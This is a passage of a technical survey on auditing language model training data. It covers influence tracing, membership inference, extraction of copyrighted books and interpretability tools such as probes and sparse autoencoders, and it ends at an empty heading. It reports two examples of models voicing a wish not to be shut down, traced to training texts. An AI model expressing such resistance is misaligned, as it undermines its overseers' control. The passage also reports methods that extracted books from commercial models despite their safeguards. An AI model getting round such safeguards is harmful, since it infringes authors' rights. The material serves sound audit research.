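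Even when *H* is quick to compute, the method still needs a gradient for every document that might matter. Grosse and colleagues had to repeat this work for each batch of queries, so they searched only a fraction of the training corpus. For some searches, they first selected documents that shared words with the query. This saves time, but it can discard the reworded and loosely related sources that text matching also misses.

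Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, computed each document's gradient once and stored it in compressed form. Their method, TrackStar, uses a random projection to reduce each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving how well any two gradients align. They applied it to an 8-billion-weight model and the whole English part of C4 (365 million passages, 160 billion tokens). The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes, whereas an infini-gram index of a corpus that size would need about 1.1 terabytes. At TrackStar's rate, gradients for the Olmo 2 corpus would take up around 2,500 terabytes. The compression also reduces accuracy. The 8-billion-weight model's scores were still improving at the largest gradient size that memory allowed.

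TrackStar scales all the compressed gradients to the same length, because otherwise passages with large gradients outrank relevant ones. In one comparison on C4, dropping this step cut the mean reciprocal rank of passages that state the fact in question from 0.252 to 0.003. But in experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, 22% of the top-ranked sentences for facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single name more weight when the text around it is very short.

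### What the influential documents contain

Grosse and colleagues examined a conversation in which a person asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant answered that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training texts shared phrases with the answer but hardly any meaning. One of them was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, wants the crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. They conclude that larger models generalize more abstractly. The comparison supports this but can't fully explain the answer, because the assistant had been fine-tuned. The influence scores came from pretrained models, so the method could not detect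 any effect of the fine-tuning data.

They also found that influence was spread over many texts, which suggests that typical behavior does not come from memorizing a handful of them. An output may therefore have no single source for an auditor to find. A text had almost no influence if it presented the key phrases in the reverse order.

Documents that influence a factual answer often do not state the fact. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues tested this on 5,415 facts. BM25 returned a passage stating the fact in its top ten results for 84.5% of them, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. They then gave the model one more training step on each top-ranked passage and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. TrackStar's passages raised its probability by 2.1 percentage points on average, and BM25's by 0.8. This test favors TrackStar somewhat, because the effect of one small training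 step depends on how well two gradients align, which is roughly what TrackStar ranks by. Still, in a separate trial on Wikipedia sentences, those labeled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.5 points, and TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.9.

Some of the passages TrackStar retrieved make sense as indirect evidence. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, one passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have inferred the city from the name. Other results look like noise. The top passage for "Cadillac was formed in the city of Detroit" was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

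The method can also expose errors in a test. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues traced 1,592 answers that had been marked wrong and found training passages that supported 28.5% of them. Many of these answers were correct alternatives. For example, the test's answer for Ricky Gervais's occupation was "comedian", and the model had answered "actor".

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test with small models similar to GPT-2. They trained one on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that could have taught certain facts. The first model learned roughly 660 of these facts, and the second failed on 261 of them. The second model got the other 400 or so right without direct evidence, perhaps by picking common answers or drawing on related facts. The removed sentences clearly mattered for the 261 lost facts, so a good method should rank them highly. But only 19% of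 the top-ten sentences that a method closely related to EK-FAC picked for these facts named both of the things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. Another 66% named just one.

This does not prove the ranking wrong, because sentences that name only one of the two may have contributed. Dai, Zhou and colleagues found support for this kind of indirect contribution in grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Dai and Zhou's team removed influential sentences that did not contain the construction being tested, and that accuracy fell more than it did after they removed the same number at random.

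### Do the scores predict retraining?

The most direct test of an influence score is to change the training data, retrain the model and check whether its output changes as predicted. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) defines the standard version of this test, the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, train models on each, and record how the models handle a particular output. They predict each result from the influence scores, usually by adding up the scores of the documents in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, averaged over many outputs. A perfect method would get 1, and random numbers would get about 0.

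Chance complicates the test, because two training runs on the same subset give different models. Researchers usually average several runs, which multiplies the cost. Vary and colleagues show that, for an ordinary correlation, noise shrinks the score to

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

where ρ is the score without noise, *R* is the number of runs per subset and λ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the data. For a small image classifier they estimated λ at 3.43, so with one run per subset even a perfect method would score only about 0.48. For two language models λ was 0.19 and 0.39, which would leave a perfect method with 0.92 and 0.85. They propose estimating λ from two runs per subset and correcting for it, which matched the accuracy of the usual five-run test with two to five times fewer runs.

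Scores in pre-training are far lower. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several methods on language models of four sizes, using 256 training subsets and 500 test passages. Its own method, also called STRIDE, learns small changes to the activations that imitate the effect of training on a subset, then searches for a few documents that best account for those changes.

| Method | What it compares | Score, 286 million weights | Score, 1.38 billion weights | Hours |
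|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Words, with rare ones counting more | 0.08 | 0.09 | 8.3 |
| GTE | Text representations from a separate model | 0.10 | 0.13 | 3.0 |
| LoGra | Projected gradients | 0.11 | 0.11 | 52.3 |
| STRIDE | Simulated effects of subsets | 0.16 | 0.17 | 9.9 |

STRIDE did best, but its correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the retrained models' rankings. On the larger model, LoGra took an estimated 52 hours and did worse than GTE, which doesn't use the model under study at all. Noise could explain scores this low only if it were much greater in pre-training than in the language models that Vary and colleagues tested. Tracing fine-tuning data was only slightly easier, with best scores of 0.16 to 0.24 on three instruction datasets of 50,000 to 100,000 examples.

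Auditors should be wary of persuasive explanations when scores are this low. Dagli and colleagues prompted a 7-billion-weight Olmo 2 model with "When humans try to shut me down, I will", and it continued "not be shut down. I will not be silenced." STRIDE traced this to a legal brief that advised federal contractors on what to do in a government shutdown. With estimates this weak, the brief may have had nothing to do with the output, though an auditor might conclude from it that the model was just repeating language from American politics.

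Methods do better when the task is to find the small set of documents behind a particular fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used an existing set of factual questions, removed the documents that each method ranked highest, and retrained the model. Removing the largest number of documents reduced factual accuracy by 30% with standard EK-FAC and by 8% with TRAK, another method based on projected gradients.

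Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. The gradient of −log *p* contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the model has learned a fact well enough that *p* = 0.99, this factor shrinks the key token's gradient to a hundredth of its size. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes it with the gradients of irrelevant words. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], whose gradient lacks that factor, and in some versions counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Removing the top documents then reduced accuracy by 46% with EK-FAC, which used both changes, and by 40% with TRAK, which used only the new loss.

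Repeated facts are harder to trace. Yu and colleagues also taught a 4-billion-weight model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents it had learned each one from. When each fact appeared in a single document, standard TRAK found about 90% of those documents. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found less than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's rate fell from 70% to 45%. Together, the new loss and the focus on top tokens raised the average rate by 35 to 72 percentage points for six of the methods tested. But the invented facts were simple and each answer was a single token, whereas an auditor usually has to trace whole paragraphs.

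### When a simple search does as well

BM25, a word-search method, did well in all the experiments with invented facts because the relevant documents contained distinctive made-up names. Word search can work just as well for grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues looked for the training sentences behind a model's choice between "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". BM25 found them perfectly because the pronoun identifies them, while the best influence method scored 30%. But influence methods did better than BM25 on two other constructions.

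Jiao, Pan and colleagues argue in *DATE-LM* (2025) that many tests favor word search because the relevant documents share names with the question. In their own test, they replaced names in the training documents, for example changing Microsoft to Google, and taught the model the altered facts. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the word-search method BM25 placed only 31% of the relevant documents in its top 50 results. Comparing gradients placed 63% in the top 50, as did comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, which requires no gradients.

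No method performed best in every test by Jiao and colleagues, and some simple tools beat all the influence methods. In one test, fewer than 100 unsafe examples were hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations. LESS, a method that compares gradients, scored 0.70 out of 1 at finding them in the training data of a small model. When the harmless data also included polite refusals of unsafe requests, its score fell to 0.52, because it often confused a refusal with a harmful answer on the same subject. WildGuard, a classifier built to recognize harmful text, scored 0.83 without the refusals and 0.82 with them. To remove toxic examples from a corpus, it may therefore be better to search for them directly than to trace them back from a model's outputs.

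Text similarity can show an auditor that a test question leaked into the training corpus, but not whether training on it affected the model. Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned small models on web text mixed with copies of mathematics problems. A method based on text similarity found the copies of 90% of the problems the models had memorized and 94% of those they had not. LoGra, which uses gradients, found 62% of the copies, and LoGra and STRIDE together found 74%, compared with about 1% by chance. To find out whether a leak inflated a model's test results, an auditor needs this evidence of the effect of training, even though the two methods together missed about a quarter of the copies.

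## Inferring the training data when it is secret

Tracing an output to its sources requires the training corpus, and the developers of the most widely used models keep theirs secret. Someone who has only the model can still try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a particular text was in the training data, or extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the text. Neither method gives a list of what the corpus contained, because both usually start from a text that the tester already has.

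### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) addresses the basic problem of using queries to a model to determine whether it was trained on a given record. The paper tests classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One dataset came from hospital discharge records, where just learning that a person is included reveals something private.

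The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the text *x*. The tester computes a score from the model's outputs and rejects the null hypothesis if the score passes a threshold. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, define the two rates that describe such a test:

- The true positive rate is the probability that the test flags *x* if the developer trained the model on a corpus that includes *x*.
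- The false positive rate is the probability that the test flags *x* if the developer removed *x* and trained on everything else.

The simplest score is the model's loss on the text, averaged over its tokens. Training on a text lowers its loss, so the test flags any text whose loss falls below a threshold. But loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so the test may flag a multiplication table that the model never trained on and miss a list of serial numbers that was in the training data.

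Reference models correct for this. The tester trains many models similar to the target, some on data that includes *x* and some on data that does not, and records each one's loss on *x*. The score is then the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained with } x)}{p(\ell \mid \text{trained without } x)}$$

where ℓ is the target model's loss on *x*. Suppose the reference losses follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1, centered on 2.8 for models that trained on *x* and 3.0 for models that did not. If the target's loss is 2.85, the ratio is about 2.7, which favors membership. For an easier text, with curves centered on 2.5 and 2.7, the same loss of 2.85 would point the other way.

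How far a tester can trust a flag depends on the proportion of candidate documents that were in the training data, as well as on the test's true and false positive rates. Suppose 1,000 of a million candidates were in the training data, and a test has a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 50 of the 1,000 members and 9,990 of the 999,000 non-members, so only about one flag in 200 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.005% while the test still caught the same 50 members.

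### How well the tests work on language models

Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Several early tests on large language models had reported AUCs of around 0.8, but their members were typically texts from before the developer stopped collecting data, and their non-members were texts from after. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after 2023. An article about a referendum in February 2023 must belong to the second group, which a reader can tell without consulting any model. Differences in topic or style can also reveal which group a text belongs to. When researchers drew both groups from the same source and period, many of the tests did little better than guessing. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is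 one of several newer benchmarks designed to control for such differences.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, examined whether the tests were failing because they used too little computation. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on random halves of text pools drawn from C4, and applied the likelihood-ratio test with 128 reference models. Under typical training conditions, with a single pass over about 20 tokens per weight, AUCs ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%, so more computation would probably not have helped much.

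Training texts were easier to detect when the model saw them more than once. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over its data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. Texts from late in training were also easier to detect, perhaps because the traces of earlier texts fade. The classification of an individual text was often unstable and could change with the order of the training data.

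Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 actually were. Half the texts in the pool were in the training data, so a random selection of 1,000 would have included about 500. If only one text in a thousand had been in the training data, only about one in 400 texts above the same threshold would have been correctly flagged.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) studied how the simpler loss test weakens as the corpus grows, using 64-token passages of web text with all duplicates removed. With less than one token of training text per weight, the test scored 0.96 on a model with 1.5 billion weights. With about seven tokens per weight, it scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Marin's 535-billion-weight model was trained on about 34 tokens per weight, and many smaller models are trained on far more per weight.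 The test should therefore be useless for the average passage in a modern corpus, though passages that occur many times are easier to detect.

### Can a test prove that a model trained on a given work?

Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference can't prove a commercial model was trained on a particular work, however good the tests become. A convincing proof needs a known false positive rate, and that rate depends on how the model would have behaved if the developer had left the work out. Outsiders don't know the rest of the corpus or the exact training procedure. Even if they did, retraining a large model many times would cost too much.

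Testers usually substitute a rate they can measure, how often the test flags other texts known to be absent. Zhang and colleagues show how far off this can be. Suppose that when a model is trained without a certain novel, randomness in training gives the novel a loss of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, while every other absent text always gets a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 never flags the other texts, so its measured false positive rate is zero, even though its false positive rate for the novel is 50%.

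Better comparison texts solve only part of the problem. A tester can compare works from just before the developer's cutoff date with works from just after it, but this can't show whether the model was trained on older works. The comparison can also fail for recent works, because the developer may have last collected data from their source a year before the official cutoff.

An author could instead compare the published work with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every excerpt of her books from its corpus, the model would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles that use the name. Publishing the book changed the rest of the corpus, so the drafts are not a fair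 comparison.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag examples that were not in the training data but closely resemble one that was. They imagine a trial in which the accused company discredits the test by running it on such lookalikes. A flag may be good evidence that the model trained on something very similar to an author's work, but this may not be enough if the author needs to show that the company used that particular text.

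### Planted strings and whole collections

Before publishing a text, a publisher can prepare a statistically sound test of whether a model later trains on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing a string at random from a large set, such as the nine-digit numbers, and adding it to a part of the web page's code that readers never see. The publisher later computes the model's loss on that string and on others from the same set, and ranks them by loss. If the model never trained on the published string, the chance that it ranks among the lowest *k* out of *n* is at most *k*/*n*. Counting a rank in the lowest ten of 1,000 as evidence of training, for example, gives a false positive rate of at most 1%. The publisher needs no reference models and no knowledge of the corpus.

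The random choice solves the Harry Potter problem, as long as people don't copy or discuss the string. But the method can't help with works already published without such a string, and a developer that thoroughly cleans the web pages it collects may delete the string before training.

A watermark spreads the same kind of signal through the text. The publisher uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists, then slightly favors words from one of them. A model that trains on enough of this text tends to favor the same words. Zhang and colleagues report that this preference can be detected when only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

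Owners of large collections can also pool weak evidence across documents. If training on a document shifts its score by a fifth of a standard deviation, the shift is undetectable in one document, but across 400 independent documents the average would shift by four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. Pooling also amplifies systematic errors. If the comparison documents' scores differ by a fifth of a standard deviation because those documents are newer, the test will give the same result even if the model never trained on the collection.

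### A framework with stated error rates

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a method for inferring whether text was in a model's training data. The method splits each document into chunks and computes several scores for each chunk, including its loss and the average log-probability of its least predictable tokens. A formula fitted to documents already known to be in or out of the training data combines these into one score. The method then compares each chunk with chunks from documents known to be outside the training data. The share of those chunks that score at least as high is the p-value.

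Averaging the p-values could hide a single telling passage, so Niu and colleagues average cot(π*p*) instead. A chunk with *p* = 0.5 contributes nothing, and one with *p* = 0.001 contributes about 318. Finally, they rank the document against *n* whole documents that the model did not train on. If *k* of these score at least as high, the document's p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{n + 1}$$

With 99 comparison documents, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. The framework also uses the document scores to test whether a collection as a whole differs from the non-members, and to list suspected members. The average share of wrong entries on such a list stays at or below a chosen limit, which Niu and colleagues set at 10%.

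Three of the four case studies use models whose training data they knew:

| Documents | Training | AUC | Members flagged at a 1% false positive rate | Members listed when half the collection was in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (Pile-arXiv) | Pre-training | 0.755 | 15.6% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic web text (Cosmopedia) | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 0.848 | 15.2% | Under a third |
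| Medical questions and answers (HealthCareMagic) | Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.970 | 53.5% | About 75% |

The fourth, BookTection, covers 165 books. It treats the 105 from 2021 or earlier as likely members and the 60 from 2023 as non-members, so the problem of dates recurs.

On the scientific papers, the loss alone gave an AUC of only 0.534, so combining scores and chunks helped considerably. In the example of a million candidates, though, the combined test would still flag only 156 members along with the same 9,990 non-members. Testing whole collections worked much better. When half the papers had been in the training data, the test detected this for about 75% of collections of 30 papers and for all collections of 100. A publisher with such a result would know that something in its collection was probably in the corpus, but could not name most of the papers.

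The error rates hold only if the comparison documents are interchangeable with the target documents that the model did not train on. Niu and colleagues prove that if the two groups' scores depart from interchangeability by δ, the bound on each error rate rises by up to δ. In the medical case, a comparison set with too many long answers raised the share of wrong entries above 10% when the model had trained on few of the target documents.

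This answers part of Zhang and colleagues' objection. A random sample of papers held back from training is a fair comparison for the rest, but no such sample exists for a famous novel. The guarantee also covers error rates across documents, so it does not give the probability that a model retrained without one particular novel would be falsely flagged. The method also needs the probability of every token, which many commercial services don't provide, and some documents that the developer has confirmed it used or left out. It is therefore better suited to an audit with some cooperation from the developer than to an accusation by an outsider.

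### Extracting books

Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as sound evidence if the passage is long and unusual and the prompt does not reveal it. A sentence from a news story could continue in many ways, so a model that reproduces the next fifty tokens exactly has almost certainly memorized them, that is, stored them in its weights during training. Reproducing shorter or more predictable text proves little, for the same reasons that a text match proves little. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on large corpora without duplicates completed unseen passages about as often as passages from their training data.

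Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, each time giving the model 50 tokens of the text and computing the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This probability is the product of the 50 token probabilities, so it is normally tiny. Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole passage is about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

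As a control, the researchers ran Llama models on four books from 2025, after training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage in one of these novels fell below the threshold by a factor of more than a trillion. Another control used Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced a few passages from one such book, but these were quotations from sources like the King James Bible. Extraction therefore shows that the words were in the training data, though they may not have come from the book itself.

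The results varied enormously between books and models. All three models below trained on Books3, which contains both novels. The figures show how much of each book lies in passages that the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

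With the 0.1% threshold, the first figure rises to about 96%. Given a few words of the opening line, Llama 3.1 70B regenerated the entire book almost word for word, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Yet Cooper and colleagues could extract only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages from the same model, and most of the 200 books showed little or no memorization in most models. Popular books were memorized most, perhaps because many copies and quotations of them circulate online.

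The amount recovered also depends on how hard the tester tries. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with prompts of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with prompts of 800 tokens.

Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, but these don't always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models in August and September 2025, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. The high Harry Potter figures were also unusual, since most experiments on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The procedure failed on a control novel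 from July 2025. All four models are now more than a year old, and the results may not hold for their successors.

A model can retain enough of a trace of a training text for membership inference to detect it, but far too little for extraction to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their test had correctly identified as training data, and could not recover any of them with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

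### How much a model could store

Morris and colleagues measured storage capacity by training small models on random strings. Such strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. To calculate how much a model had memorized, they took the number of bits needed to write down the whole dataset without the model and subtracted the number needed with its help. The amount memorized grew with the size of the dataset and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

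At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put a corpus of 15 trillion tokens at about 7 terabytes. That is just under four bits per token, which is reasonable for well-compressed text. The model could hold at most about 0.05% of this corpus. Uncompressed, the corpus would take up around 60 terabytes, and the model could hold less than 0.01% of it. Either way, the model could not contain most of its training data word for word, even if it stored nothing else.

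The estimate is rough. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight from earlier work, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in a similar experiment with random data. The rate of 3.6 bits also may not hold for larger models, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with no more than 20 million weights. If it did hold for Marin's 535-billion-weight model, the model could store about 3% of its 18 trillion tokens.

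For the 8-billion-weight model, 0.05% of the corpus is nearly 8 billion tokens, or about 60,000 novels of 130,000 tokens each. The limit on capacity therefore doesn't rule out extracting entire books, and an author can't use it to determine whether the model has stored a particular book.

### What a negative result means

Pythia 12B was trained on all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, yet Cooper and colleagues could extract less than half a percent of the book. If the corpus had been secret, Rowling might have concluded that the developer had not used her book.

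A negative result from a membership test can also be weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data. If a test flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members, negative results are almost as common for members (95%) as for non-members (99%). An author who thought it equally likely that a model had or had not trained on her book should therefore lower her estimate only from 50% to 49% after a negative result. Such a result is substantial evidence only when the test would probably have detected the text. This might be true of a string that a publisher had planted on thousands of pages, if experiments had shown that models retain such strings.

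An outsider with access only to the model can sometimes prove that a text was in the training data, but can almost never prove that it was not. Showing that a text was absent requires the data itself or a proof from the developer.

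## Reading a model's internal representations

Membership inference and extraction work from a model's outputs. Someone who has the weights can also examine the computation behind them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviors for testing audit tools, compares several ways of doing this against ordinary chat access. A chat user can set the model's standing instructions and exchange messages with it. An auditor who runs the weights on her own computer can also pause the model after any layer, copy the vector of activations for any token, change it, and let the model finish.

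The logit lens is a quick way to read such a vector. A model normally multiplies its last vector by a table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The auditor applies the same table to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the tokens that score highest. The method needs no training, but its results are limited to single tokens.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. Suppose an auditor wants to find where a model encodes whether a noun is singular or plural. She runs labeled sentences with both kinds of noun through the model and saves the vector at the noun from one layer. The simplest probe subtracts the average singular vector from the average plural one to get a direction. If vectors had only two numbers, and the singular average were (1, 3) and the plural average (3, 2), the direction would be (2, −1).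 She scores a vector by taking its dot product with this direction, which means multiplying the two number by number and adding the products. The singular average scores −1 and the plural average scores 4, so she could set the threshold halfway between, at 1.5. A new vector of (2.8, 2.1) scores 3.5 and counts as plural.

Researchers more often fit the direction by logistic regression:

$$p(\text{plural} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

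Here *h* is the vector, *w* is the direction and *b* is a number that sets the threshold. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The auditor then has a direction and can use it to compute a probability for any new sentence. She can repeat this at each layer to see where the property becomes readable.

An auditor has to score a probe on sentences it was not trained on, because a linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers can usually fit any labels on 4,097 examples, even random ones. A high score on new sentences shows that a simple formula can recover the property from the activations, but not that the model uses the property. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026), a study of a video model, makes the same point about probes in general. The probe may also have learned something correlated with the property. For example, if the plural sentences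 were all longer than the singular ones, a probe meant to detect plurals might have learned to detect length. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the model may encode it in a way that no single direction captures.

### More features than numbers

A probe finds only the property that someone thought to label. Listing everything a vector encodes is harder because superposition makes the features overlap.

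Text mentions a huge variety of things, such as cities, chemicals and programming errors, but any one passage mentions very few of them. A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/64, so if each stands for a feature, reading one picks up only a little of the other. With this small error, a network can represent many more than 4,096 features.

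The error is easy to see with three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87). The network adds the directions of the active features, and reads each feature by taking the dot product of that sum with the feature's direction. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −0.5.

| Active features | Resulting vector | Readings for A, B, C | With negatives set to zero |
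|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A is active alone, setting the negative readings to zero removes the error. When A and B are active at equal strength, they interfere, and each appears at half its true strength. All three at equal strength cancel out. Some combinations are impossible to tell apart because they produce the same vector. For example, strengths of 1, 1 and 0 produce (0.5, 0.87), and so do strengths of 2, 2 and 1.

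The arrangement works well if the features are rare. If three features are each active on 1% of tokens, independently of one another, only about 1% of the tokens with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, the share is 57%. Tiny experimental networks that must fit five features into two numbers represent only the two most important when features are common, but represent all five, arranged in a pentagon, when features are rare.

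### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition without any labels. It is a small extra network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, which describes a public set of such tools for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, give the two steps as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

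The encoder, on the left, turns the vector *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*(*x*). The function σ sets most of them to zero. In Gemma Scope 2, it does this to every strength below a threshold that the autoencoder learns separately for each feature. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction, which is one column of *W*<sub>dec</sub>, and adds the results to get *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*. Training minimizes

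$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ for each feature with nonzero strength, so a feature is worth using only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. A higher λ gives shorter descriptions that leave out more of the vector.

The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more directions than the vector has numbers can reproduce the same vector in many ways. In the three-feature example, strengths of 1, 1 and 0 reconstruct (0.5, 0.87) perfectly, and so do 2, 2 and 1. The penalty is 2λ for the first set and 3λ for the second, so training favors the first. This is the right choice if few features are active at once, but if the network had combined all three, the autoencoder would describe the vector incorrectly despite reconstructing it perfectly.

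Some autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest feature strengths instead of using a penalty. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release from Alibaba's Qwen team, keeps 50 or 100 features per token. At each layer of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, it rewrites vectors of 4,096 numbers using a dictionary of about 65,000 features.

Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages in which it is strongest and ask a language model what they have in common. McDougall and colleagues test a label by giving it to a model with a shuffled list of passages and asking which ones activate the feature. Features that are active less often tend to score slightly better on this test. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source system that writes and scores labels automatically, since nobody could label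 millions of features by hand. A researcher who already has a property in mind can look for related features by comparing the average strength of every feature on texts that have the property and texts that don't.

Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), shows a feature labeled as online scams and fraudulent emails. It responds to "Nigerian Prince", "defrauding" and "spot a scam". The last phrase usually appears in advice about avoiding fraud, so the feature's response to an email indicates the email's subject but does not show that the model considers the email fraudulent.

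### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes a vector at one point in the network, but not how the model computed it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. A transcoder is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input, using a few active features at a time, so it approximates that step of the computation in a simplified form.

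Transcoders let researchers trace causes from one layer to the next. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, they can calculate the direct effect of one transcoder feature on a later one by multiplication, then add up these effects along each path. They use the results to draw an attribution graph for a prompt and one token of the answer. The graph's nodes are the features active on that prompt, and its arrows show how much each feature contributed to the next. Researchers then remove the weak nodes. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a graph might show features for Dallas strengthening features for Texas, which strengthen the answer, Austin.

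McDougall and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of several layers at once. Graphs built from these features need fewer nodes, because a feature that persists through many layers appears only once.

Each attribution graph covers a single prompt. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain that they adopted these graphs mainly to avoid a side effect of superposition. Because features overlap, the weights also connect features that have no useful relation to each other. A map of everything the network can do would include all these accidental connections, but a graph for one prompt can leave out those whose features are inactive.

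Some researchers think the extra dictionaries are unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the city-to-capital task through the ordinary neurons inside the MLPs of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state. Because these neurons are already part of the model, this approach requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error.

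### Descriptions in words

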